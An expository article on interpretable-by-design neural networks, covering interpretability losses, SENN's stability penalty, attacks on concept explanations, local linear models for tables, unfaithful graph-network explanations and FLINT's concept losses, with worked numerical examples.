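# Interpretable-by-design neural networks and the disagreement over which properties to train for

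## What interpretable by design means and how a property becomes a loss

A neural network is interpretable by design if its builders chose its structure or training so that a person can follow how it reaches a decision. A network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the name of a bird. It does this in layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and in most networks nobody decides what the numbers in them stand for. Such a network can classify birds very well even when thousands of the values in its hidden layers don't correspond to any wing, beak or colour a person could name.

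One response is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained network unchanged and computes an explanation for it afterwards. The explanation may be a second, simpler model that imitates the network, or a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected the output. The other is to decide in advance what a reader should be able to see, then build or train the network to show it. Often that means giving the network concepts, which are units meant to stand for something a person recognises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such networks "self-interpretable" and treats "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms.

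### The argument for building it in

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for the second approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a judge who relies on it cannot know whether the defendant in front of her belongs to the other 10%.

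Output fidelity is how often an interpreter gives the same prediction as the model it explains. High output fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it, and high output fidelity would not have exposed the mistake.

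Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models predict less accurately, calling the general trade-off a myth. Her evidence is good for tables of features that already mean something. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained far more by reading its models and correcting the data. Similarly, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. For images, where the raw inputs are pixels, she claims only that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy. The question is still open for language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible loss of expressive power among the field's unsolved problems.

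Another objection is that interpretable models, even if accurate, may not be easy to understand. *No silver bullet* (2023) points out that even a decision tree, the textbook example of a readable model, can mislead someone who reads the reasons for a prediction directly from it. The path through the tree may include many features that make no difference to the outcome. Finding the few that do takes further computation, though this is fast for decision trees. Even with a readable model, getting a good explanation takes extra work, and someone has to define what a good explanation is.

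### The training objective

Training needs that answer in the form of a number. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing on its training examples. The training procedure works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss, makes all these changes together, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The standard loss contains prediction error and nothing else. Two networks with the same error therefore get the same loss, however legible one of them may be. To make legibility count, designers add terms:

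total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × (interpretability loss 1) + λ₂ × (interpretability loss 2) + …

Each interpretability loss is large when the network lacks some property and small when the network has it. The weight λ sets how much that loss counts relative to prediction loss. With λ = 0.2, training accepts up to 0.2 of extra prediction loss in return for reducing the interpretability loss by 1. A weight of zero removes the interpretability loss from training, and a very large weight makes prediction count for little. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the same formula with a single weight, C, and also allow hard constraints, which the model may not violate. They suggest setting C either by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking predictions on data held back from training, or by asking what trade-off the user wants. Cross-validation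 on predictions alone cannot determine how much interpretability is worth, so a person always has to make part of the choice. The weights also don't carry over from one paper to the next, since each loss has its own scale.

For example, a classifier might label emails as spam (+1) or not spam (−1) based on whether the message contains a link (x₁) and whether it arrived at night (x₂). Each feature is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive score means spam. In this example, the two features are unrelated, and each is "yes" half the time. The link feature matches the right label in 80% of emails and the night feature in 60%. If the prediction loss is half the average squared gap between score and label, the loss is lowest when w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.2.

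Suppose the designer wants the classifier to use as few features as possible. The standard tool is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Training then minimises the prediction loss plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), which changes the best coefficients.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction loss | Emails classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 80% |
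| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.34 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | none: every score is 0 |

The second coefficient becomes exactly zero once λ reaches 0.2. Raising w₂ slightly above zero lowers the prediction loss at a rate of 0.2 per unit and raises the penalty at a rate of λ per unit, so from that point on it no longer reduces the total. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would shrink w₂ without ever making it exactly zero, because a square is flat at zero. In this example, dropping the night feature causes no new errors, since the link feature already decided the sign of every score. At λ = 0.6 the classifier is as simple as possible, but useless. *Regularization path of L1- Logistic Regression*, from the documentation of the open-source machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows the same pattern on real measurements of iris flowers. All four coefficients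 are exactly zero under the strongest penalty and can become non-zero one after another as the penalty loosens.

The designer wanted few features, but the loss penalises absolute values because a count of features has no slope for training to follow. Moving w₂ from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, leaves the count at two but lowers the sum of absolute values. Interpretability losses generally rely on stand-ins like this sum. A designer describes a property in words, picks a quantity that should track it, and then often replaces that quantity with one that training can lower step by step.

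A model can satisfy the stand-in without having the property. A short list of features helps a reader of a medical table, but as Rudin and colleagues remark, hardly anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that a sparse language model can still contain units that respond to several unrelated things.

### Loss, architecture and data

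*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding a property to the loss and building it into the architecture. An interpretability loss can be added to any network, but it only encourages the property and doesn't guarantee that it will hold on inputs unlike the training data. An architecture that cannot violate the property guarantees it on every input, so it needs no interpretability loss.

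In the email example, the architectural route is to delete x₂ from the formula, so the classifier ignores arrival time whatever the data. The L1 penalty removed the same feature only because the link was the better clue. On data where arrival time was the better clue, it would have kept arrival time and dropped the link. The architectural route guarantees which feature is ignored, but the designer must know beforehand what to leave out.

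The distinction also affects which methods count as "interpretable by design". Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, a survey of May 2025, call interpretability strong if the interpretable component helps to produce the output, and weak if it acts only indirectly, for instance through the loss during training. Gao and colleagues' survey is stricter, and counts a method as intrinsic only if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the prediction. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, train a classifier together with an interpreter that branches off from its hidden layers, and they call the result interpretable by design. It is weakly interpretable under Di Marino and colleagues' definition, but Gao and colleagues' definition would exclude it,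 since the interpreter's concepts can be changed without changing the classifier's prediction. The wider usage, which covers explanations built into the training as well as those built into the computation, is more practical here because the stricter one would exclude much of the work on interpretability losses.

The third route is the training data. For example, people label each bird photograph by whether the wing is brown, and one unit in the network learns to predict that label. The labels still affect the parameters through a loss, the error on the wing label, but the unit's meaning comes from the annotators. No formula about sparsity or structure could have supplied that meaning. An L1 penalty can leave a network with five active units without identifying what they represent.

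Labels cost money, and someone has to choose the vocabulary before training starts. Parekh and colleagues decline to compare their system with methods that use a known dictionary of concepts, because those methods assume labels that theirs doesn't need. Concept labels are still used to train large models, however. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes the standard training pipeline at five points, including by adding concept annotations. It uses them from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, because fine-tuning has to rework representations that have already formed. Many models combine two or all three of the routes.

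### No agreed set of properties

These methods leave open which properties to train for. Parekh and colleagues observed that several by-design methods turn desirable properties into losses, but that there is "no consensus on these properties". They then proposed their own set.

Zachary Lipton made an earlier version of this complaint in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which first circulated in 2016. He found that many papers declared their models interpretable without arguing for it. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it were only quasi-scientific. His reading of the literature pointed to the second. He also argued that people ask for interpretability when what they want is hard to write as a function, since otherwise they would include it in the training objective. Interpretability losses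 are an attempt to express part of what they want as a function.

Rudin and colleagues are less troubled, because they think interpretability varies by domain just as measures of predictive performance do, and that a complete list of interpretability metrics would be as futile as a complete list of performance metrics. Differences between domains explain much of the variety, since a doctor with a risk table and an engineer with a camera need different things, but designers also disagree within a domain. Di Marino and colleagues describe two successive image classifiers from one line of work. The first has a loss for reconstructing the input, and the second drops that loss and adds two others.

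The number of designs has meanwhile grown. Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families, according to whether the explanation consists of attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. For models that attach a coefficient to each input feature, they list six kinds of constraint on the coefficients alone. Gao and colleagues, who cover only language models, also identify five groups, but only two of them, those built on transparent functions and on concepts, clearly match families in the earlier list. Di Marino and colleagues found 1,226 papers from 2017 to 2024 and kept 26. One reason for excluding a paper was that it advertised an interpretable model but presented a post-hoc method.

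The field's terminology is unsettled. Of the 15 participants from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 thought "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) states that the community has failed to formalise an agreed definition of interpretability. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes a formal definition but acknowledges that researchers hold many different views of what "simple" means.

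Without a shared definition, researchers use quantities they can compute. Gao and colleagues report that evaluations of intrinsically interpretable language models rely mainly on proxies such as sparsity, modularity and disentanglement (the separation of distinct factors into distinct parts of the network). Several designs train for these quantities, so a model may score well on them only because its loss included them.

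## Stability: training a network to behave like a linear model near each input

A person can read a linear model, such as the spam classifier, from its coefficients, which show how much each clue adds to the score. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tried to make a model that can be read this way but is as flexible as a deep network. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes a weighted sum, using a neural network to choose new weights for every input. If these weights can change freely, the sum may be correct even when the weights misdescribe how the model responds to its input. SENN's training therefore includes a loss that encourages stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

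### A weighted sum whose weights change

In its usual form, a SENN computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here x is the input, hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i, and θᵢ(x) is that concept's coefficient for this input. The explanation of a prediction is the list of k concept values with their coefficients. For a table with meaningful columns, the concepts can be the columns themselves, so that h(x) = x. Pixels make poor units of explanation, so for images SENN learns its concepts, partly through an autoencoder loss that penalizes errors in reconstructing the image from them.

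The general definition combines the products θᵢhᵢ with a function g, which need not be a sum, and sets five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | How SENN meets it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | g is monotone and handles each product separately, so no product alters the effect of another | Architecture: g is a plain sum |
| P2 | Raising a product never lowers the output | Architecture: g is a plain sum |
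| P3 | Near any input, the coefficients change little when the concepts change little | Loss: the gradient penalty encourages this without guaranteeing it |
| P4 | Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input | Neither: a person has to judge |
| P5 | The number of concepts, k, is small | Architecture: the designer sets k, and the application determines what counts as small |

Formally, P3 requires that every input x₀ have a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Both δ and L may vary with x₀, because a single bound for all inputs could be too restrictive for irregular data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that without such a condition, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable.

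### Why the weights need a constraint

Suppose the function to learn is f = x₁ + x₂, and the concepts are the two raw features. One network can learn it by giving both features a coefficient of 1, and another by using the coefficients θ₁(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/x₁ and θ₂(x) = 0. At the point (2, 3), the second network's coefficients are 2.5 and 0, and both networks output 5. They agree at every point where x₁ isn't zero, so prediction loss can't distinguish them. Each input gives only one equation, but there are as many unknown coefficients as concepts.

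Only the coefficients (1, 1) explain the function. Someone who read (2.5, 0) would wrongly conclude that the second feature has no effect. If x₂ rises from 3 to 4, the output rises to 6, because the network recomputes its first coefficient as 3.

In an ordinary linear model, a coefficient is also a slope: it gives the change in output per unit of change in the feature. SENN's loss pushes the coefficients back towards that meaning. If z = h(x) stands for the concept values, the chain rule of calculus gives

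∇ₓf = ∇_z f · Jʰ(x)

The left side lists the slopes of f with respect to the inputs, and ∇_z f lists its slopes with respect to the concepts. Jʰ(x), the Jacobian, is a table of the slopes of every concept with respect to every input. If θ were constant, ∇_z f would equal θ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to match ∇_z f near each input, but this is hard to enforce directly. They put θ(x) in the place of ∇_z f in the chain rule and penalise the remaining gap:

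L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJʰ(x)‖

Standard software can compute every term, so training can lower the penalty step by step. In the example, the concepts are the inputs, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the slopes of f are (1, 1).

| Coefficients at (2, 3) | Output | ∇f − θ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | (−1.5, 1) | √3.25 ≈ 1.80 |

By the product rule, the gradient of the weighted sum f has two parts, one from the concepts changing and one from the coefficients changing. The penalty L_θ subtracts the first part, θᵀJʰ, and measures the length of the remainder, h₁∇θ₁ + … + hₖ∇θₖ. This length is zero when the coefficients are constant, but also when the terms in the sum cancel out. The penalty does not limit how fast the concepts themselves change.

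### SENN's experiments

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on easy data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, SENN classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried (λ = 1). On ProPublica's COMPAS data, its accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a model of that size.

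To measure stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the point that maximises the change in the explanation divided by the change in the concepts. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the post-hoc methods they tested, which included LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. If anything, the comparison understated SENN's advantage, because they could use its gradients to look for the worst case, while LIME got a blind search of 40 tries and the other methods 200. A weaker search makes a method look more stable than it is. In one demonstration, they added noise to an image of a digit. The predicted probability moved by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. Stability traded off against accuracy as λ rose, although the penalty often improved accuracy too,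 probably by reducing overfitting.

Their faithfulness test removes one feature or concept at a time by setting its coefficient to zero, then correlates the drop in the predicted class's probability with the relevance that the explanation assigned. They report an advantage for SENN over LIME and SHAP, but this is weak evidence, because the test holds the other coefficients fixed and so can't detect the failure that the gradient penalty is meant to prevent. The network with coefficients (2.5, 0) would pass perfectly, because deleting the first coefficient lowers the output by 5 and deleting the second changes nothing.

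Four graduate students, including Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, later rebuilt SENN from scratch because the public code seemed to have a major bug. According to their blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they reached similar accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but the penalty reduced accuracy significantly more than the original paper had reported. They also had trouble finding explanations that made sense, and the ones they found weren't typical.

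### Stable coefficients, unstable concepts

An explanation from SENN includes both concept values and coefficients, but the loss covers only the coefficients. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the concept values of a SENN trained with 12 concepts on MNIST. Starting from an image of a 9, they searched for an altered version whose concept values resembled those of a 2, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. An extra term in the search kept the predicted label at 9.

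The altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but its concept values were now close to those of the 2, while the coefficients had barely changed. Measured by concept values, altered images across the test set tended to be closer to some image of a different digit than natural images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

SENN's stability measure can miss this entirely because it divides by the change in concepts, so a big jump in the concepts improves the score. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar attack on PrototypeDL, an earlier network that explains an image by its distances to stored prototypes (15 in this case). PrototypeDL's coefficients are the same for every input, so it gets a perfect stability score of zero. Yet the attack altered an image of a 2 so that its nearest prototype was a 0, while the network still classified it as a 2.

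The attack searches for the worst case and gives little indication of how often ordinary variation between images would have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest defending against it by training on such altered images or by bounding how fast the concepts may change with the input. P3 relates coefficients to concepts but not concepts to inputs, and the bound would fill that gap.

### Checking nearby points instead of slopes

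In tabular data, the columns can serve as the concepts, which keeps the concepts stable but leaves the coefficients unconstrained. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a deep network to output a separate linear model for each row. They minimise prediction loss plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and argue that the network learns to give neighbouring rows similar linear models without a stability loss. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the linear model for one point correctly classified 84% of its neighbours when they used 10 from each class, and 77% when they used 200. This shows that the local models often classify nearby points correctly, but a model can do so with the wrong coefficients.

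Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* that the coefficients can be badly wrong. They generated data from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, so each feature's true effect depends on the value of the other. They then read off the coefficients at one arbitrarily chosen test point, (−0.095, −0.333).

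| | True value | Mesomorphic network | With Local Fidelity Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 (noise alone) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original network predicts almost as well as the noise allows, but its coefficients imply that neither feature matters. Hammer and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty, and a simple example supports their explanation. Of all the coefficient pairs that output 5 at (2, 3), the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1.67), which uses only the feature with the larger value. The true pair, (1, 1), has a sum of 2. The L1 penalty also applies to the intercept, which acts like a feature whose value is always 1. When both features are well below 1 in size, as here, the penalty is smallest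 if the intercept produces the whole prediction.

An obvious fix is to penalise the squared distance between the coefficients and the slopes of f, which is the square of SENN's penalty when the concepts are the raw features. Hammer and colleagues reject it for two reasons. A deep network's output can have tiny, rapid fluctuations, so its slope at a single point may reflect noise instead of the surrounding trend. Training on slopes also requires differentiating a derivative, which takes much more memory and computation when a table has many features.

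Their alternative, Local Fidelity Regularization (LFR), compares predictions at points a short distance apart. For each training row x, it picks a neighbour x′ with the same class or a similar target value, and creates a synthetic point at a random position on the line between them:

x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

It then keeps the linear model from x, applies it to x̃, and compares the result with the network's own output there. The penalty is the average squared gap over K such points:

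L_LFR = (1/K) Σ (f(x̃) − [w₀(x) + w₁(x)x̃₁ + … + wₚ(x)x̃ₚ])²

In the earlier example, suppose x is (2, 3) and x̃ is (2, 4). The network outputs 6 at x̃. The coefficients (1, 1) also give 6, but (2.5, 0) still give 5, for a squared gap of 1. However, LFR tests the coefficients only in the directions in which neighbours lie. If all the neighbours of (2, 3) lay on the line from the origin through that point, (2.5, 0) would match the network's output at every one of them. So where features rise and fall together in the data, the coefficients can still vary somewhat without being penalised.

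Hammer and colleagues tested LFR on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic tasks with known feature effects, using an error measure that approximates the squared error of the local slopes. On the hardest task, a step-like function, LFR lowered the error from 3.95 to 0.13 with one type of underlying network, while LIME's error was 3.20. With two of the other three network types, the error fell much less, from 4.47 to 3.45 and from 3.12 to 2.34. This measure is close to what LFR trains for, so an improvement was likely. On measures based only on how features rank by importance, most methods performed about equally. The clearest exception was the step-like task, where the correlation with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among features, rose from 0.34 to 0.81.

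LFR also raised accuracy on five of seven real datasets. The average AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.808 to 0.818. CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, averaged 0.829. Plain logistic regression, which uses the same coefficients for every input and needs no stability loss, averaged 0.820, so input-dependent coefficients did not improve the average over fixed ones on these datasets.

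Another way to limit the freedom is to stop a network from producing the coefficients. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a large pretrained model for tables to find training rows similar to the new one. It fits a linear correction to those rows by regression and adds it to a linear model shared by the whole dataset. Because one correction must fit many rows at once, it can't be tailored to a single output. Over 386 evaluations, the method came within 1.1 percentage points of the accuracy of TabICLv2, the pretrained model it uses. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients don't show how the features influenced which rows the method retrieved.

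### Graph networks that hide the answer in the explanation

Graph networks have a similar problem, even though their explanations contain no coefficients. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Many self-explainable graph networks have an extractor that selects part of the graph, called a subgraph, and a classifier that predicts from that subgraph alone. The subgraph is the explanation. Researchers usually test its faithfulness in two ways. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation does.

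*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of several such networks, including some based on prototypes, with random subgraphs of the same size. On molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, replacing the graph with one prototype network's explanation changed whether the answer was right in only 7% of cases, against 20% for random subgraphs. On a synthetic task where a small motif determines the label, the same architecture classified every graph correctly, but its explanations did worse than random subgraphs on the same measure, at 59% against 50%. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when the software translates prototypes back into nodes and edges.

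*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph that determines the class has zero faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to include every cause of the prediction.

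A more serious failure is an explanation that has nothing to do with the decision. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then maps violet to "yes" and green to "no". Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way.

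These networks meet even Gao and colleagues' strict definition of intrinsic interpretability, since swapping green for violet flips the prediction. But the real decision happens in the extractor, before the network produces the explanation.

Azzolin and colleagues then deliberately trained three designs on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations, such as the punctuation in a film review. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations closely matched the intended ones, and accuracy mostly stayed within about two points of normal. One network averaged only 42% accuracy on digit images converted to graphs, but 95% when trained to give the background as its explanation. Evidently, a network can find it easier to learn to encode the answer in its explanation than to find the relevant part of the image.

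Even without sabotage, a network can classify accurately while its explanations highlight irrelevant parts of the input. With ordinary losses and settings that favour small explanations, one design classified 87% of the digit graphs correctly while highlighting background pixels. Another design, GSAT, highlighted the digits themselves and reached 95%. The failure therefore isn't inevitable, but the person training the network has little control over whether it occurs.

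Existing tests often miss these explanations because each makes only one kind of change. On the red-and-blue task, a test that replaces everything outside the explanation with the equivalent part of another graph rejected at most 3% of the planted explanations. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test, which keeps the explanation, adds back many different portions of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction. It rejected about half of the planted explanations on the red-and-blue task and all of them on the digits. It may reject sound explanations, because a partial graph can look unlike anything in the training data. It also does not penalise explanations for being too long. On film reviews, it rejected none of GSAT's explanations, because GSAT returned the entire review as its explanation.

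A penalty on the size of the explanation would stop a network from returning everything, but it can also cause harm. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why a graph network often selects different edges when it runs again on its own explanation. The network scores each edge using information from neighbouring nodes, and down-weighting the rest of the graph changes that information. Tai and colleagues propose that the network gives important edges their own signal, which keeps their scores steady, while the scores of many other edges depend on their surroundings.

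In their experiments on synthetic graphs, this division held while the size penalty was weak. At a weight of 0.5, even the important edges became sensitive to their surroundings and accuracy fell from 95–97% to about 93%. Accuracy fell to 81% at a weight of 1. Their correction, Self-Denoising, needs no retraining. It runs the network twice and lowers each edge's score in proportion to how much that score changed between runs. This added 4–6% to the computing time and brought explanations closer to the known answers. But it would miss some false explanations. If the extractor from the red-and-blue task runs on the green node alone, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes, treats the tie as "no", and selects green again.

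## Four losses for learned concepts: output fidelity, conciseness, diversity and input reconstruction

SENN computes new coefficients for every input, so it needs a loss to keep them stable. FLINT (Framework to Learn with Interpretation), proposed by Parekh and colleagues, uses the same coefficients for every input, and its losses shape the concepts instead. Nobody names or labels these concepts beforehand, so the losses have to make training produce useful ones. Parekh and colleagues describe their losses as a minimal set that is sufficient for relevant interpretations. Each loss prevents a particular failure, but concepts can score well on three of the four properties and still explain nothing.

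### A classifier with an interpreter attached

FLINT trains two networks together. The predictor, f, is an ordinary image classifier. The interpreter, g, takes the outputs of one or two of f's later hidden layers as input and makes its own prediction from them. Keeping the networks separate lets f be any deep network, so that the need for a readable explanation doesn't reduce f's accuracy.

The interpreter has two parts. A small network of about three layers turns the hidden-layer outputs into J non-negative concept values, φ₁(x) to φ_J(x). These J functions form the concept dictionary, and J was between 24 and 36 in the main experiments. A linear layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the concept values, using fixed weights, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A third network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the concept values and is used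 mainly to train the concept functions.

To explain a prediction, FLINT calculates how much each concept contributed to the predicted class ŷ. The contribution of concept j is its value times its weight for that class, and the relevance score divides this by the largest contribution in absolute value:

rⱼ(x) = φⱼ(x)wⱼ,ŷ / maxᵢ |φᵢ(x)wᵢ,ŷ|

Suppose a drawing has the concept values (4, 1, 0, 2), and the weights for "dog" are (0.5, 1, 3, −0.5). The contributions are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the relevance scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The third concept has the largest weight, but its relevance is 0 because it is inactive in this drawing. The explanation lists the concepts whose relevance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.2. Averaging the scores over all the training images that the model classifies as dogs gives a global explanation of the class.

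Relevance is calculated only for the predicted class, so it can be high for a concept that has no effect on the probabilities. For example, a concept that adds 2 to the score of every class could get a relevance of 1, but it wouldn't change the probabilities because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

### Output fidelity

The first loss ties the interpreter to the predictor. If f_c(x) and g_c(x) are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c, it is

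L_of = −Σₓ Σ_c g_c(x) log f_c(x)

This is the only loss that involves the interpreter's linear layer. Without it, the weights would keep their random starting values and the relevance scores would be meaningless.

In this form, the loss encourages g to give the same answer as f but not the same probabilities. If f gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an interpreter that copies them exactly has a loss of 0.80, while one that puts all its probability on the first class has a loss of 0.36. Output fidelity counts matching answers, so it would be the same for both, but g's confidence is a poor guide to f's.

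When Parekh and colleagues gave this loss too much weight, the concepts became class-exclusive, meaning that each input activated one concept and each concept corresponded to one class. The explanation for classifying a picture as a dog is then just that the dog concept is active. The interpreter's output fidelity can be perfect, but a reader learns only the predicted class.

### Conciseness and diversity

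Conciseness means that few concepts are needed to explain any one prediction, and diversity means that different inputs use different concepts. FLINT measures both with entropy, which is low when a set of probabilities is concentrated on one option and high when it is spread evenly. Parekh and colleagues took the idea from *SUBIC* (Jain, Zepeda and colleagues, 2017), an image-search system with a network that turns images into compact codes made of blocks, each with a single active position. Its training penalised high entropy within each block, so that one position would dominate, and rewarded high entropy across a batch of images, so that every position would be used.

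To apply entropy to concept values, FLINT first converts them to probabilities with softmax:

pᵢ = e^φᵢ / Σⱼ e^φⱼ and E(φ) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With four concepts, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) become probabilities of about 0.948, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.017, and the entropy is 0.26 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) become four probabilities of 0.25, with an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the highest possible value. An L1 penalty would be the same for both, since each set of activations adds up to 4.

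Minimising the entropy of each input's concept activations promotes conciseness, but a network could achieve this by activating the same concept for every image. FLINT therefore also averages the activations over a batch and maximises the entropy of the average. For a batch of four inputs, the two entropies distinguish the possible cases as follows.

| Batch | Average entropy per input (should be low) | Entropy of the averaged activations (should be high) |
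|---|---|---|
| Each input activates a different concept at 4 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| All inputs activate the same concept at 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Every input activates all four concepts at 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Only the first batch does well on both. Diversity without conciseness would accept the third batch, in which every explanation includes the whole dictionary.

However, a class-exclusive dictionary could also produce the first batch. If the four inputs belong to four classes and each class has its own concept, both entropy terms are as good as in the table. Parekh and colleagues say that diversity helps to avoid this outcome. It can if there are more concepts than classes, because a dictionary with one concept per class leaves some concepts unused, but the penalty for this is small. With 25 concepts and ten equally common classes, each activating its own concept at 4, fifteen concepts are never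 active, but the entropy of the averaged activations is only 0.02 below its maximum of 3.22.

This shortfall is small because FLINT averages the raw activations before applying softmax. Each class-exclusive concept is active in a tenth of the images, so its average is only 0.4, and softmax gives 0.4 and 0 nearly equal probabilities. Jain and colleagues instead apply softmax to each image's activations and then average the probabilities. By their formula, the same dictionary would fall 0.35 short of the maximum.

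### Why an L1 term is still needed

Entropy depends on the size of the activations as well as on how many concepts are active, because softmax exaggerates differences between large numbers.

| Activations | Entropy | Sum of activations (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.27 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.26 | 4 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 8 |
| (7, 3, 3, 3) | 0.26 | 16 |

The first four rows each use a single concept, so they are equally concise to a reader, but scaling up the activations lowers the entropy from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. Training can therefore reduce the loss by increasing the active concept's value without making any explanation shorter. In the last row, adding 3 to every value in (4, 0, 0, 0) makes all four concepts active but leaves the entropy unchanged, so an explanation can also get longer without raising the loss.

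Parekh and colleagues report that this lack of control over size often led to poor optimisation, so they added an L1 penalty. The combined loss is

L_cd = −E(φ̄) + Σₓ E(φ(x)) + η Σₓ ‖φ(x)‖₁

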